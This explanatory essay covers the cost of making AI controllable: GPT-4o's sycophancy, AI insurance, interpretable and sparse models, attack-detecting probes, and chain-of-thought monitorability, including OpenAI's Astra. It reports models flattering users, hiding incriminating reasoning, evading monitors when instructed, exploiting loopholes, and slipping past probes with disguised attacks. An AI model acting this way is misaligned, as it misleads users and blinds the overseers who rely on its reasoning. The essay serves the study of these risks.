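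An explanation is most useful to someone who has information the AI lacks. If the AI rated a borrower as riskier for being unemployed, and you know that the borrower has just found a job, you can correct the forecast. Chan found that participants failed to think through such cases in advance, and undervalued explanations that would have made their decisions more accurate. If business buyers make the same mistake, a developer will earn less from explanations than they are worth to its customers.

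### When users reward the wrong thing

Customers can also reward a model for being pleasant when an honest one would serve them better. GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, became a well-known example in April 2025.

In post-training, OpenAI scores each answer by combining several reward signals. An update that it finished releasing on 25 April added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal favoured agreeable answers. OpenAI later said that the changes also weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

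In a made-up example of how that can happen, a user asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The frank answer wins by 8 to 6 if only quality counts, but the flattering one wins by 7.5 to 6.5 if the two scores are averaged. Over many thousands of comparisons that use the average, the model learns to flatter.

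OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release checks tested specifically for flattery, and OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising terrible ideas. On 28 April OpenAI began replacing the update with an earlier version of GPT-4o.

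Users approved of the flattery in individual answers, then mocked it when they saw examples collected on social media. The backlash worked quickly because anyone could recognise the fault. A milder bias that raised approval without embarrassing anybody might have stayed in the product for a long time.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, many users complained that they had lost a warmer companion. Within days, the company brought it back for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, again over protests and petitions. The company said that by then only 0.1 per cent of users chose it on a given day.

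That figure understates the model's appeal, because most people never change the default and free users no longer had the choice. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users, so even a tiny share could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Many of them valued GPT-4o's warmth, and some were paying for access to it. They also learned that their control was limited, since OpenAI could remove a model they relied on at any time.

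Users can also put saving time ahead of careful checking, as when a busy clerk approves an agent's requests for permission without reading them closely. A developer that follows its customers' immediate reactions may therefore make its product harder to supervise while its satisfaction scores rise.

### Control for the buyer, or for everyone else?

A spending cap on the refund agent protects the shop, so the shop has an obvious reason to pay for it. The externality problem arises again with a safeguard that stops the same model from producing fake intimate images, because the people it protects have never dealt with the shop or the developer. The shop gains almost nothing from this safeguard, and loses a little if the model becomes more likely to refuse innocent requests.

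People use the phrase "human control" to mean both control by people in general and control by the businesses that use AI. *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in September 2026 that advanced AI must remain under human control, while also calling for businesses to have more control over AI models. Microsoft can sell business control as a feature, but it does not automatically protect anyone else. A shop with complete control over its agent could instruct it to stall customers with valid claims.

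Chan's main experiment shows how a buyer's interests can work against understanding the AI. Participants acted as loan officers deciding on real $10,000 loans, and chose whether to see an AI's prediction of default and the explanation for it. Some received a fixed 50-cent bonus, while others received a dollar only if the loan was repaid, which gave them the same incentive as the lender.

When explanations revealed that the AI penalised borrowers for being female or non-White, participants became more likely to override its profitable recommendation. But those whose bonus depended on repayment sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations. They did this less when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics, which suggests they were avoiding an uncomfortable fact more than the effort of reading. Real lenders have compliance departments and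 face discrimination law, so they may behave better than online participants playing for a dollar, but they also have much more money at stake.

The Cambridge survey shows a similar divide between financial firms and regulators. Among regulators, 56 per cent named opaque, unexplainable models as a risk, compared with 37 per cent of firms. But only 42 per cent of regulators named the loss of human oversight, compared with 55 per cent of firms. Firms seem to worry more about losing control of their operations than about being unable to explain them. Only half of the firms said they used any explainability method, and about half of the vendors rated their clients' expertise with such tools as low or nonexistent.

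### Can lawsuits and insurance put a price on uncontrolled behaviour?

Liability can make a company that buys an AI system bear the losses the system causes other people. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was trivial, but the ruling gives any shop that uses an AI agent to handle refunds a reason to care what the agent promises customers.

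The airline paid, not a model developer. Customers in that position can demand better controls from their suppliers or try to recover the money under their contracts. They disagree with regulators about who should be responsible. In the Cambridge survey, 38 per cent of regulators would hold the financial firm primarily accountable for harm from AI, but only 18 per cent of firms and 16 per cent of vendors agreed. No more than 8 per cent of any group supported direct liability for vendors.

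Some families have sued AI developers directly. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence. The mother of a 14-year-old had earlier sued the chatbot company Character.AI, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims in that case to proceed. The parties in the Character.AI case agreed to settle in January 2026. A settlement costs the developer money, but it leaves no court ruling on which design would have been safe enough.

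Insurance could turn such risks into a regular bill. Suppose the refund agent has a 1-in-50 chance of causing a $500,000 claim each year. The expected loss is $10,000, and an insurer adding 40 per cent for costs and profit would charge $14,000. If spending caps and approval steps reduced the chance to 1 in 200, the premium would fall to $3,500. The shop would then pay up to an extra $10,500 a year for a model with those controls, even if it didn't care about the people the agent might harm.

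This works only if the insurer knows roughly how much the controls reduce the risk. So far, many insurers have prepared to exclude AI instead. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the US market, published forms that let insurers remove generative AI from business liability cover. The broadest form excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that insurers' filings had produced 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force.

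A record in force means that an insurer may use the wording in that state, but the record does not show how many policies contain it. The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin expects that to become clear only as customers renew (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Other insurers' policies do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

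An exclusion pushes the loss back onto the business, which ought to make it more careful, but only if it knows about the exclusion. In *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, Lucas (2026) warns brokers that most of their clients have not checked. A blanket exclusion also applies no matter how carefully an agent is capped, so better controls earn no discount. Earlier exclusions for cyberattacks were less disruptive because businesses could already buy separate cyber cover. Rosanes found no equivalent for generative AI from insurers operating under full state approval.

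Insurance tied to audits would reward control more precisely, and a few companies have begun to sell it. Since 2025, Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, has offered cover that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines a standard for agents with audits and insurance. Still, most businesses have not bought AI-specific policies, according to Erin Kenneally, whose own company aims to sell underwriters evidence about AI risk (reported in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Hinton 2026). Insurers also cannot simply reuse their cyber questionnaires, because standard cyber controls did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents, by the count Hinton gives.

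Insurance is even harder to price when many customers rely on the same AI models. Insurers can cover house fires because few of their customers' houses burn on the same day. In the Cambridge survey, 76 per cent of financial firms used OpenAI's models, so a single faulty update could lead a large share of an insurer's customers to file claims at once. Auditing one shop's refund agent would do little to reduce that risk.

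## Is a model built to be understood less capable?

Customers rarely pay extra for a model they can understand, so developers have little reason to build one if it performs much worse or needs much more computing. For tables of data such as credit records, an understandable model is often about as accurate as an opaque one. Making language models understandable has meant anything from a modest loss of quality to hundreds of times more computing, depending on how much of the model researchers wanted to understand.

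### Credit records and other tables

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman argued that accuracy and simplicity conflict. He compared the decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions, with the random forest, which builds many trees and takes a vote among them. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. In his comparisons, forests were much more accurate than trees at recognising distorted printed letters, but only slightly more accurate at predicting diabetes from medical data.

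*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls the trade-off between accuracy and understandability a myth for data that come in meaningful columns, such as age or number of late payments. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped far more than the choice of algorithm, because the team could spot errors in the data, correct them and train again. Understandability therefore improved performance in that case, and the most accurate models the team found were simple ones.

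Finding a simple model that is also accurate takes some work. One method scores each candidate by its error rate plus a penalty for every rule, and picks the one with the lowest score. With a penalty of 0.01 per rule, a hypothetical four-rule model with a 30 per cent error rate scores 0.34, so it would be chosen over a fifteen-rule model with a 27 per cent error rate, which scores 0.42. There are so many possible rule lists that a program has to eliminate most of them without checking each one.

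A program of this kind, CORELS, took less than a minute to find a three-rule model for predicting whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, would be arrested again within two years. The model predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. According to Rudin, it is as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors. The extra factors create more opportunities for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of 130-item forms will contain an error.

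The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence against Breiman than it looks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and it is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin's better evidence is that standard machine-learning methods also predicted rearrest no better than interpretable ones.

The credit-scoring company FICO provided a more direct test in 2018. Its Explainable Machine Learning Challenge gave entrants about 10,000 anonymised applications for home-equity credit and asked them to predict which applicants would fall seriously behind on payments, and to explain the predictions. Rudin's team built a model people could follow, rather than explaining an opaque one afterwards. The model grouped the columns of data into small scores, such as one for past delinquency, and combined them. The entry won a recognition award. On these data, both readable models and neural networks get a little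 over 70 per cent of cases right, compared with about 52 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome.

Rudin explains such results with what Breiman himself had named the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Many different models often fit a dataset about equally well. If thousands of them fall within a percentage point of the best, at least one is likely to be simple enough to read. This is not a proof, but it is plausible for credit. Repayment depends partly on illnesses and job losses that aren't in the data, so a simple model can use most of the information that is.

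For this kind of data, accuracy is often not the main obstacle to using interpretable models. Rudin argues that companies still sell opaque models, even though simple ones do well, largely for commercial reasons: a company that charges for each prediction could lose its business if customers could copy three rules onto a card. Interpretable models also require more skill and computing, and many organisations lack analysts who know how to build them.

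### Why text is harder

A credit record has a column for late payments, but the customer's email about the torn coat is a string of characters with no list of the features that matter. A language model has to learn those features during training, and it may learn a billion or more that nobody has named.

The argument from many models is also weaker here. Many different networks predict text about equally well, but all of them may be too complicated for people to understand. Language models have kept improving as developers made them larger, which suggests that much of their complexity is useful. But Rudin thinks raw data do not rule out interpretability, since developers can build some forms of it into image models without losing accuracy.

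The clothing shop could avoid part of the problem by using a language model to turn the email into a short form (days since purchase, type of damage, photo attached) and a scorecard to make the decision. The language model would remain opaque, but the manager could spot its mistakes by comparing the form with the email. This suits refunds because the policy has only a few criteria, but it would not help much with an agent that writes software.

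### Removing most of the connections

In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to many others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to train language models with very few connections. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily help represent many unrelated concepts, which reduces the superposition that makes ordinary models hard to interpret.

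The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance, holding the removed parts at their average values. The remaining "circuit" was about 16 times smaller than the one in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

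The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another detects whether it is single or double. Later in the network, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier in the text) uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to choose the matching closing mark. Across the tasks, deleting only the few parts in a circuit severely damaged performance, which is good evidence that the model actually uses these circuits to perform the tasks.

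Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, so the signal weakens as the text gets longer. The researchers therefore expected a long nested list to make the model err, and it did. Such lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, so reading the small model had revealed a fault in models that nobody could read.

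Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, both to train and to run, as an ordinary model of the same capability. That is an alignment tax of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 per cent, and Leike thought that even 10 per cent might be prohibitive. Much of the extra computing is needed because AI chips multiply full grids of numbers quickly but gain little speed when many of the numbers are scattered zeros. Better software could reduce the extra computing, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

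The models are also small. Making a model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made it both more capable and more readable, but the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They examined three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work, finding that people can explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

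OpenAI does not sell these models, and their main use may be as research tools. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a "bridge" that translates between their internal signals. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across the bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to output the other type. A developer might one day use this method to study a narrow behaviour such as deception without having to make the whole model sparse, but the results are preliminary.

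### Passing every word through named concepts

Guide Labs, a start-up, chose a less demanding compromise. Its Steerling-8B has 8 billion weights, most of them in a conventional network that nobody can read in detail. Just before the output, a "concept module" splits the network's internal signal into separate parts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. All the performance figures for Steerling below come from the company. Since June 2026, it has offered the model to invited customers through a platform that *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes as a research preview.

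The score for each possible output word is a sum:

score = named concepts + discovered concepts + residual

The named concepts come from a library of more than 33,000 topics and styles that Guide Labs built before training. Its software extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into a manageable list and used the list to label over a trillion tokens of text. The model learns roughly 100,000 more concepts by itself. The residual is whatever the concepts do not capture.

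Suppose the refund agent ran on Steerling and the word "approved" scored 10. The module might attribute 4 points to "product defects", 1 to "formal tone", 4 to discovered concepts and 1 to the residual. These points add up exactly to the score because the model computes the score by adding them. A developer can also turn a concept up or down without retraining the model. Steerling can also identify the words in the prompt that affected an answer and find similar passages in its training data, although similarity does not prove that those passages caused the answer.

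The breakdown would not show the manager why the network classified a torn lining as a product defect, because that classification happens before the signal reaches the concept module. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that over 84 per cent of the contribution to each token comes from concepts. That figure includes discovered concepts as well as named ones, so it overstates how much of the output comes from ideas that people defined in advance.

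A commenter in a forum discussion of the model *Steerling-8B* objected that training a model to match labels could make it look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no effect on its decisions. The architecture partly addresses this objection because each concept's contribution is part of the score, but the label can still be wrong or incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. They had a language model rate how well the words each concept promotes matched its label, and the average after the final stage of training was 3.8 out of 5.

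#### What Steerling gives up

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling with open models of similar size released between 2023 and early 2025. Each score is an average across standard tests, seven for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
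| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version of Steerling scores about 11 per cent below the average of the others, which fits the company's description of "within approximately 10%". The instruction-following version, the kind a shop would use, scores about 26 per cent below. None of these models is close to the frontier. Steerling's base version solved 44 per cent of a set of school maths problems that leading models could already solve nearly all of before its release.

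At least part of the gap has other causes. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. Guide Labs also trained Steerling on too little maths and code at first, and for much of the training hid so many words in each passage that the model had little context to learn from. Steerling's score on a test of general knowledge fell by about a quarter from its peak before the company corrected the problem in a later stage.

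Madsen and colleagues trained pairs of smaller models, with and without the concept module, to isolate its effect on capability. They conclude that the module reduces capability only slightly and that the loss does not grow with scale. The evidence for this is encouraging but not decisive. The module made up 89 per cent of all the weights in the smallest models, compared with 4 per cent in Steerling. Models with the module therefore started at a disadvantage that shrank as they grew, which makes them appear to improve faster than they otherwise would. At full size, the main comparison is with other organisations' models, which differ in many ways besides the module.

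The residual involved a clearer trade-off. Without it, every part of the output would have to pass through a concept. Guide Labs tried this in a smaller version, but the model lost so much capability that the company kept the residual. It accepted some loss of readability, even though readability is its main selling point.

The built-in controls also have a drawback. Madsen and colleagues turned up chosen concepts and had a language model score the text for how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it read. The improved model's combined score was 1.148 out of 2. In an earlier version, naming and describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.156. Turning up the concept produced a stronger effect but worse writing. A business that wants a more formal tone might do just as well by asking for it in the prompt.

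### Reading an ordinary model afterwards

Developers can also keep the model's design unchanged and study the model after training. One of the least compute-intensive tools for this is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal signals. To build one that detects requests for help with cyberattacks, engineers collect examples of harmful and harmless requests, run them through the model and record the numbers from one of its middle layers. They then train the probe to tell the two groups apart. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

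*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Having a second language model check every request can double the cost of a service. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as such a check, because it reads internal signals that Gemini computes anyway.

An early, simple probe averaged its score over the whole input, so one harmful request hidden in a very long computer program barely changed the result. The probe missed 99 per cent of these attacks. The team then changed the probe to average its score over each stretch of ten tokens and use the highest average. The improved probe missed only 3 per cent, even though the team had trained it only on short inputs.

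The probe that the team selected had an overall error of 2.64 per cent, compared with 2.04 per cent when Gemini 2.5 Flash did the checking and 2.21 per cent for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so they conceal larger differences:

| Type of attack | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
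| Short, direct requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Known tricks for evading safeguards | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Conversations that turn harmful gradually | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that another model disguised as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

False alarms matter because attacks are rare. The probe wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of short, ordinary requests. Out of a million such requests and 100 direct attacks, it would catch about 91 of the attacks and wrongly flag about 7,000 ordinary requests. Blocking every flagged request would risk losing customers.

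The solution was to use the probe for clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a language model. Passing 8 per cent of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper combination also did better than Flash, at about a fiftieth of its cost, though the margins of error in these comparisons are wide. Google now uses probes in public versions of Gemini.

A probe is commercially appealing because it leaves the model's answers and speed almost unchanged, and the developer has to retrain only the probe. Compared with a sparse model, it has to add very little revenue or prevent very little harm to justify its cost. It also protects the developer against misuse that could cause embarrassment or attract regulators.

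But a probe detects only what its engineers trained it to detect. It might flag a refund request as fraudulent without showing which part of the email looked suspicious, and it could not show why the boots failed to qualify. Madsen and colleagues also note that a probe can find information in a model that the model never uses. They have a competing product to sell, but the point is sound and rests on other researchers' experiments. This matters little for detecting attacks, where the probe only has to be right, but a great deal to a lender that has to explain why a model refused a loan.

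More ambitious tools try to map all of a model's concepts after training, as Anthropic's researchers tried to do with Claude 3 Sonnet. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that such maps can depend on the random numbers used to start the search, and that a random map does as well as a trained one on some tests. Rudin also warns that an explanation that matches the model's behaviour 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and the user may not know in which cases.

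### Can people rely on a partial view?

Interpretability may never become complete enough to rely on. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) want developers to make interpretability a design requirement, but accept that current methods need a lot of expert labour and do not scale to frontier models. They also warn that several different explanations may fit the same behaviour, and that an auditor could accept a convincing explanation that fails under closer examination. False confidence could be worse than admitted ignorance if it led a company to give an agent more freedom.

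Amodei replies that partial progress in interpretability is useful, since each advance helps developers find more faults. In an experiment at Anthropic, one team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, and some teams made good use of interpretability tools. The exercise was easier than real work because the teams knew there was a flaw to find, and it does not show how they would have done without the tools. The bracket-counting circuit is a better example in one respect, because nobody had planted that fault.

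These examples support using partial tools to find faults, but not to prove that a model has none. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a refund agent has a hidden flaw, and a scan detects 60 per cent of such flaws without ever raising a false alarm. If the scan finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 9 per cent. That makes a cheap scan well worth running, but the shop should still keep its spending cap.

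## Does readable reasoning cost AI models capability?

Developers adopted the chain of thought because it made models more capable, and for several years it also gave them readable reasoning without a trade-off. This is changing because better models can do more without writing anything down, and every word of reasoning costs money. Keeping the reasoning informative may therefore mean paying for longer text or accepting a weaker model. The penalties measured so far are far smaller than those of a sparse model, but nobody has shown that the methods for keeping reasoning informative work on frontier models.

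### Why models write their reasoning down

A language model produces one token at a time. For each token, it passes numbers through a fixed stack of layers, each of which performs one stage of the calculation, so the number of layers limits how many steps it can do in sequence in a single pass. The model can get around this limit by writing down an intermediate result and using that text as input for the next step. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down your working in a hard maths problem. A hypothetical model with 100 layers cannot complete a calculation with 1,000 steps that each depend on the last in one pass, but 50 tokens of working give it up to 5,000 layers in sequence.

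*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and research groups, explains why readable reasoning matters for safety. Transformers, the design behind nearly all frontier models, use the written text as working memory, so any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through it. A model planning something complicated would therefore have to write part of the plan where people could read it. Tomek Korbak, a co-author, thinks the field was lucky, since models might have reasoned in strings of numbers instead. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025), he adds that models struggle to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to.

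A model's written reasoning is not a complete record, because the model can do easy steps without writing them down. Lanham, Chen and colleagues warned in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that reasoning which improves an answer may not explain how the model reached it. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers put hints in questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Using a hint takes little reasoning, though, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks that a model can solve only by writing out the steps.

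### From rewarding steps to rewarding answers

*Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 OpenAI paper, suggested that developers could improve both a model's reasoning and its results by checking every step. The researchers trained two graders for mathematical solutions, one using only whether the final answer was right and the other using human judgements of each step. A language model then wrote many solutions to each problem, and each grader picked the one it scored highest. The step-by-step grader's choices were right 78.2 per cent of the time, against 72.4 per cent for the other grader's. OpenAI called this a negative alignment tax, but cautioned that the result might not hold outside mathematics.

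The industry then shifted towards rewarding final answers instead of individual steps. Having people judge every step is expensive, while a computer can check the final answer to a maths problem almost for free. In January 2025 DeepSeek described training a model, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct final answers and a basic output format. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent during training. DeepSeek had also tried grading individual steps, but found that steps were hard to define and check, and that the model could easily exploit the grader.

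R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, since nothing in its training rewarded readability. For the commercial model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. For an English question, a chain of thought in which 90 per cent of the words were English earned 0.9. This slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept the reward because people preferred the result. It is one of the few cases in which a developer has published evidence that making reasoning more readable lowered a model's performance.

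Reasoning written in English is not necessarily honest, and grading it can teach a model to mislead. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, explains that the company therefore now tries to reward results without supervising the reasoning behind them. This rules out the kind of step-by-step grading that looked promising in 2023.

Keeping a model's reasoning from its graders during training sacrifices little capability, but it takes care. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its graders in about 8 per cent of training episodes. It was at least the second such accident at the company. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, blames inadequate processes, and a developer in a hurry is likely to neglect the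 safeguards that prevent such accidents.

Even a company that follows the rule can lose some readability. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* finds that rewarding safe-looking answers can also make the reasoning look safe, partly because the model carries the habit over from its answers to its reasoning. The paper also tests two changes to training that gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than the usual method. At least some of the lost readability therefore comes from crude training and isn't necessary for a better model.

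### What the 2025 warning asked for

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* calls readable reasoning a fragile opportunity and lists four ways to lose it: reasoning may drift away from legible English, developers may train on it directly, training aimed at something else may change it, or new designs may let models reason in internal numbers instead of text. Any of these can result from a developer trying to make a better or cheaper product.

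The paper recommended that developers build tests of monitorability, publish the results alongside each model, and consider those results when deciding how to train and whether to release. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if the newer version's reasoning was much harder to follow. Developers faced no penalty for ignoring these recommendations. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body funded by the leading developers, also called for standard tests and published results in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The brief recommended treating readable reasoning as one of several layers of protection.

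### The monitorability tax

A developer can sometimes get more readable reasoning by running a smaller model for longer. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, and that a smaller model given more time to reason could match a larger one working at low effort while being more monitorable. The smaller model used more computing overall, and OpenAI calls this extra computing the monitorability tax.

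The tax depends on how much computing each token needs and how many tokens the model writes:

tax = (small model's computing per token ÷ large model's) × (small model's tokens ÷ large model's) − 1

Suppose the smaller model needs half as much computing per token as the larger one but writes three times as many tokens. It then uses 50 per cent more computing per request. The developer could limit the increase by using the smaller model only where mistakes matter most. If it handled one request in twenty, and all requests had previously needed the same amount of computing, total computing would rise by 2.5 per cent.

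Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, notes that OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80 per cent more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol at similar performance. Luna would therefore use more computing than Sol only if it needed more than about 56 per cent as much computing per token as Sol does. Raschka compares length and performance, not monitorability, and he doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable because it writes less. His doubt is reasonable, since a longer chain may just contain more wrong turns. However, Guan and colleagues measured monitorability, and their results suggest that the extra text helps on average.

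Longer reasoning also takes more time, which matters more in a live chat than in a refund queue. The biggest limitation is that, while a smaller model can replace a large one run at low effort, there may be no smaller model that can match the best model at full effort. For the hardest tasks, a developer that insists on the more readable model gives up capability as well as using more computing.

### GPT-6 Astra

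This trade-off became a public dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, two days before the model's release, the technology publication The Information reported that part of Astra used recurrent depth, a design also known as a looped transformer.

An ordinary transformer passes the numbers for each token through every layer once. A looped transformer passes them through some of the same layers again before it outputs a word. Raschka's example is Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model that runs each token through its 22 blocks of layers twice. This gives it 44 stages of calculation with only 22 sets of weights to store.

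The commercial attraction of looping is efficiency, and many businesses are complaining about their AI bills. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing. Raschka is more cautious, because running 22 blocks twice takes about as much computing as running 44 blocks once, so the direct saving is in memory. He cites a September 2026 study that is a better guide to what looping itself contributes, because it held computing per token, total weights and working memory roughly equal. It estimated that looping reduced the computing needed for training by 6.8 to 18 per cent, and even the lower figure would save a lot of money for a company that spends billions on training.

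#### What OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI has not published Astra's design. According to Kahn, several OpenAI researchers said that the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which comes close to admitting that it uses some. Pachocki posted a statement that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models was within a factor of two of GPT-4, a model from 2023, but he did not mention looping. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some looping, but notes that Pachocki's statement would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers. Three months later, the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still said only that Astra "reportedly" has a looped design.

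In its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, OpenAI acknowledged that the model's reasoning was less useful to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. In tests where OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. According to Raschka, the more detailed system card mostly associates the decline with shorter and less informative reasoning.

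OpenAI released Astra anyway, on the grounds that it behaved better. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is relevant evidence, but if the system that raised the flags relied partly on the chain of thought, less informative reasoning could also have reduced their number. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, which it said takes significant computing power. According to Gizmodo, the system card set a limit on further degradation of monitoring but did not define that limit.

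#### The critics and Pachocki's defence

According to Hashim, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded to the original report by writing that, if true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of apparently crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed to a July incident in which OpenAI's models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct what had happened.

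Part of the alarm about looped models is mistaken, because they can still write out their reasoning. Looping only adds calculation before each token. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, a model within Pachocki's limit would have at most 200 stages of calculation per token, while a chain of 5,000 tokens would give it up to a million in sequence. Long reasoning would therefore still have to pass through text. A model that looped a hundred times would be much more worrying, because it could do internally what might otherwise take a hundred tokens of written reasoning.

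Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried about that progression. They thought Astra might be readable enough, but feared that OpenAI had made the technique respectable and that competitors would take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. This is another example of the race problem, in which one developer's restraint achieves little if its rivals do not follow.

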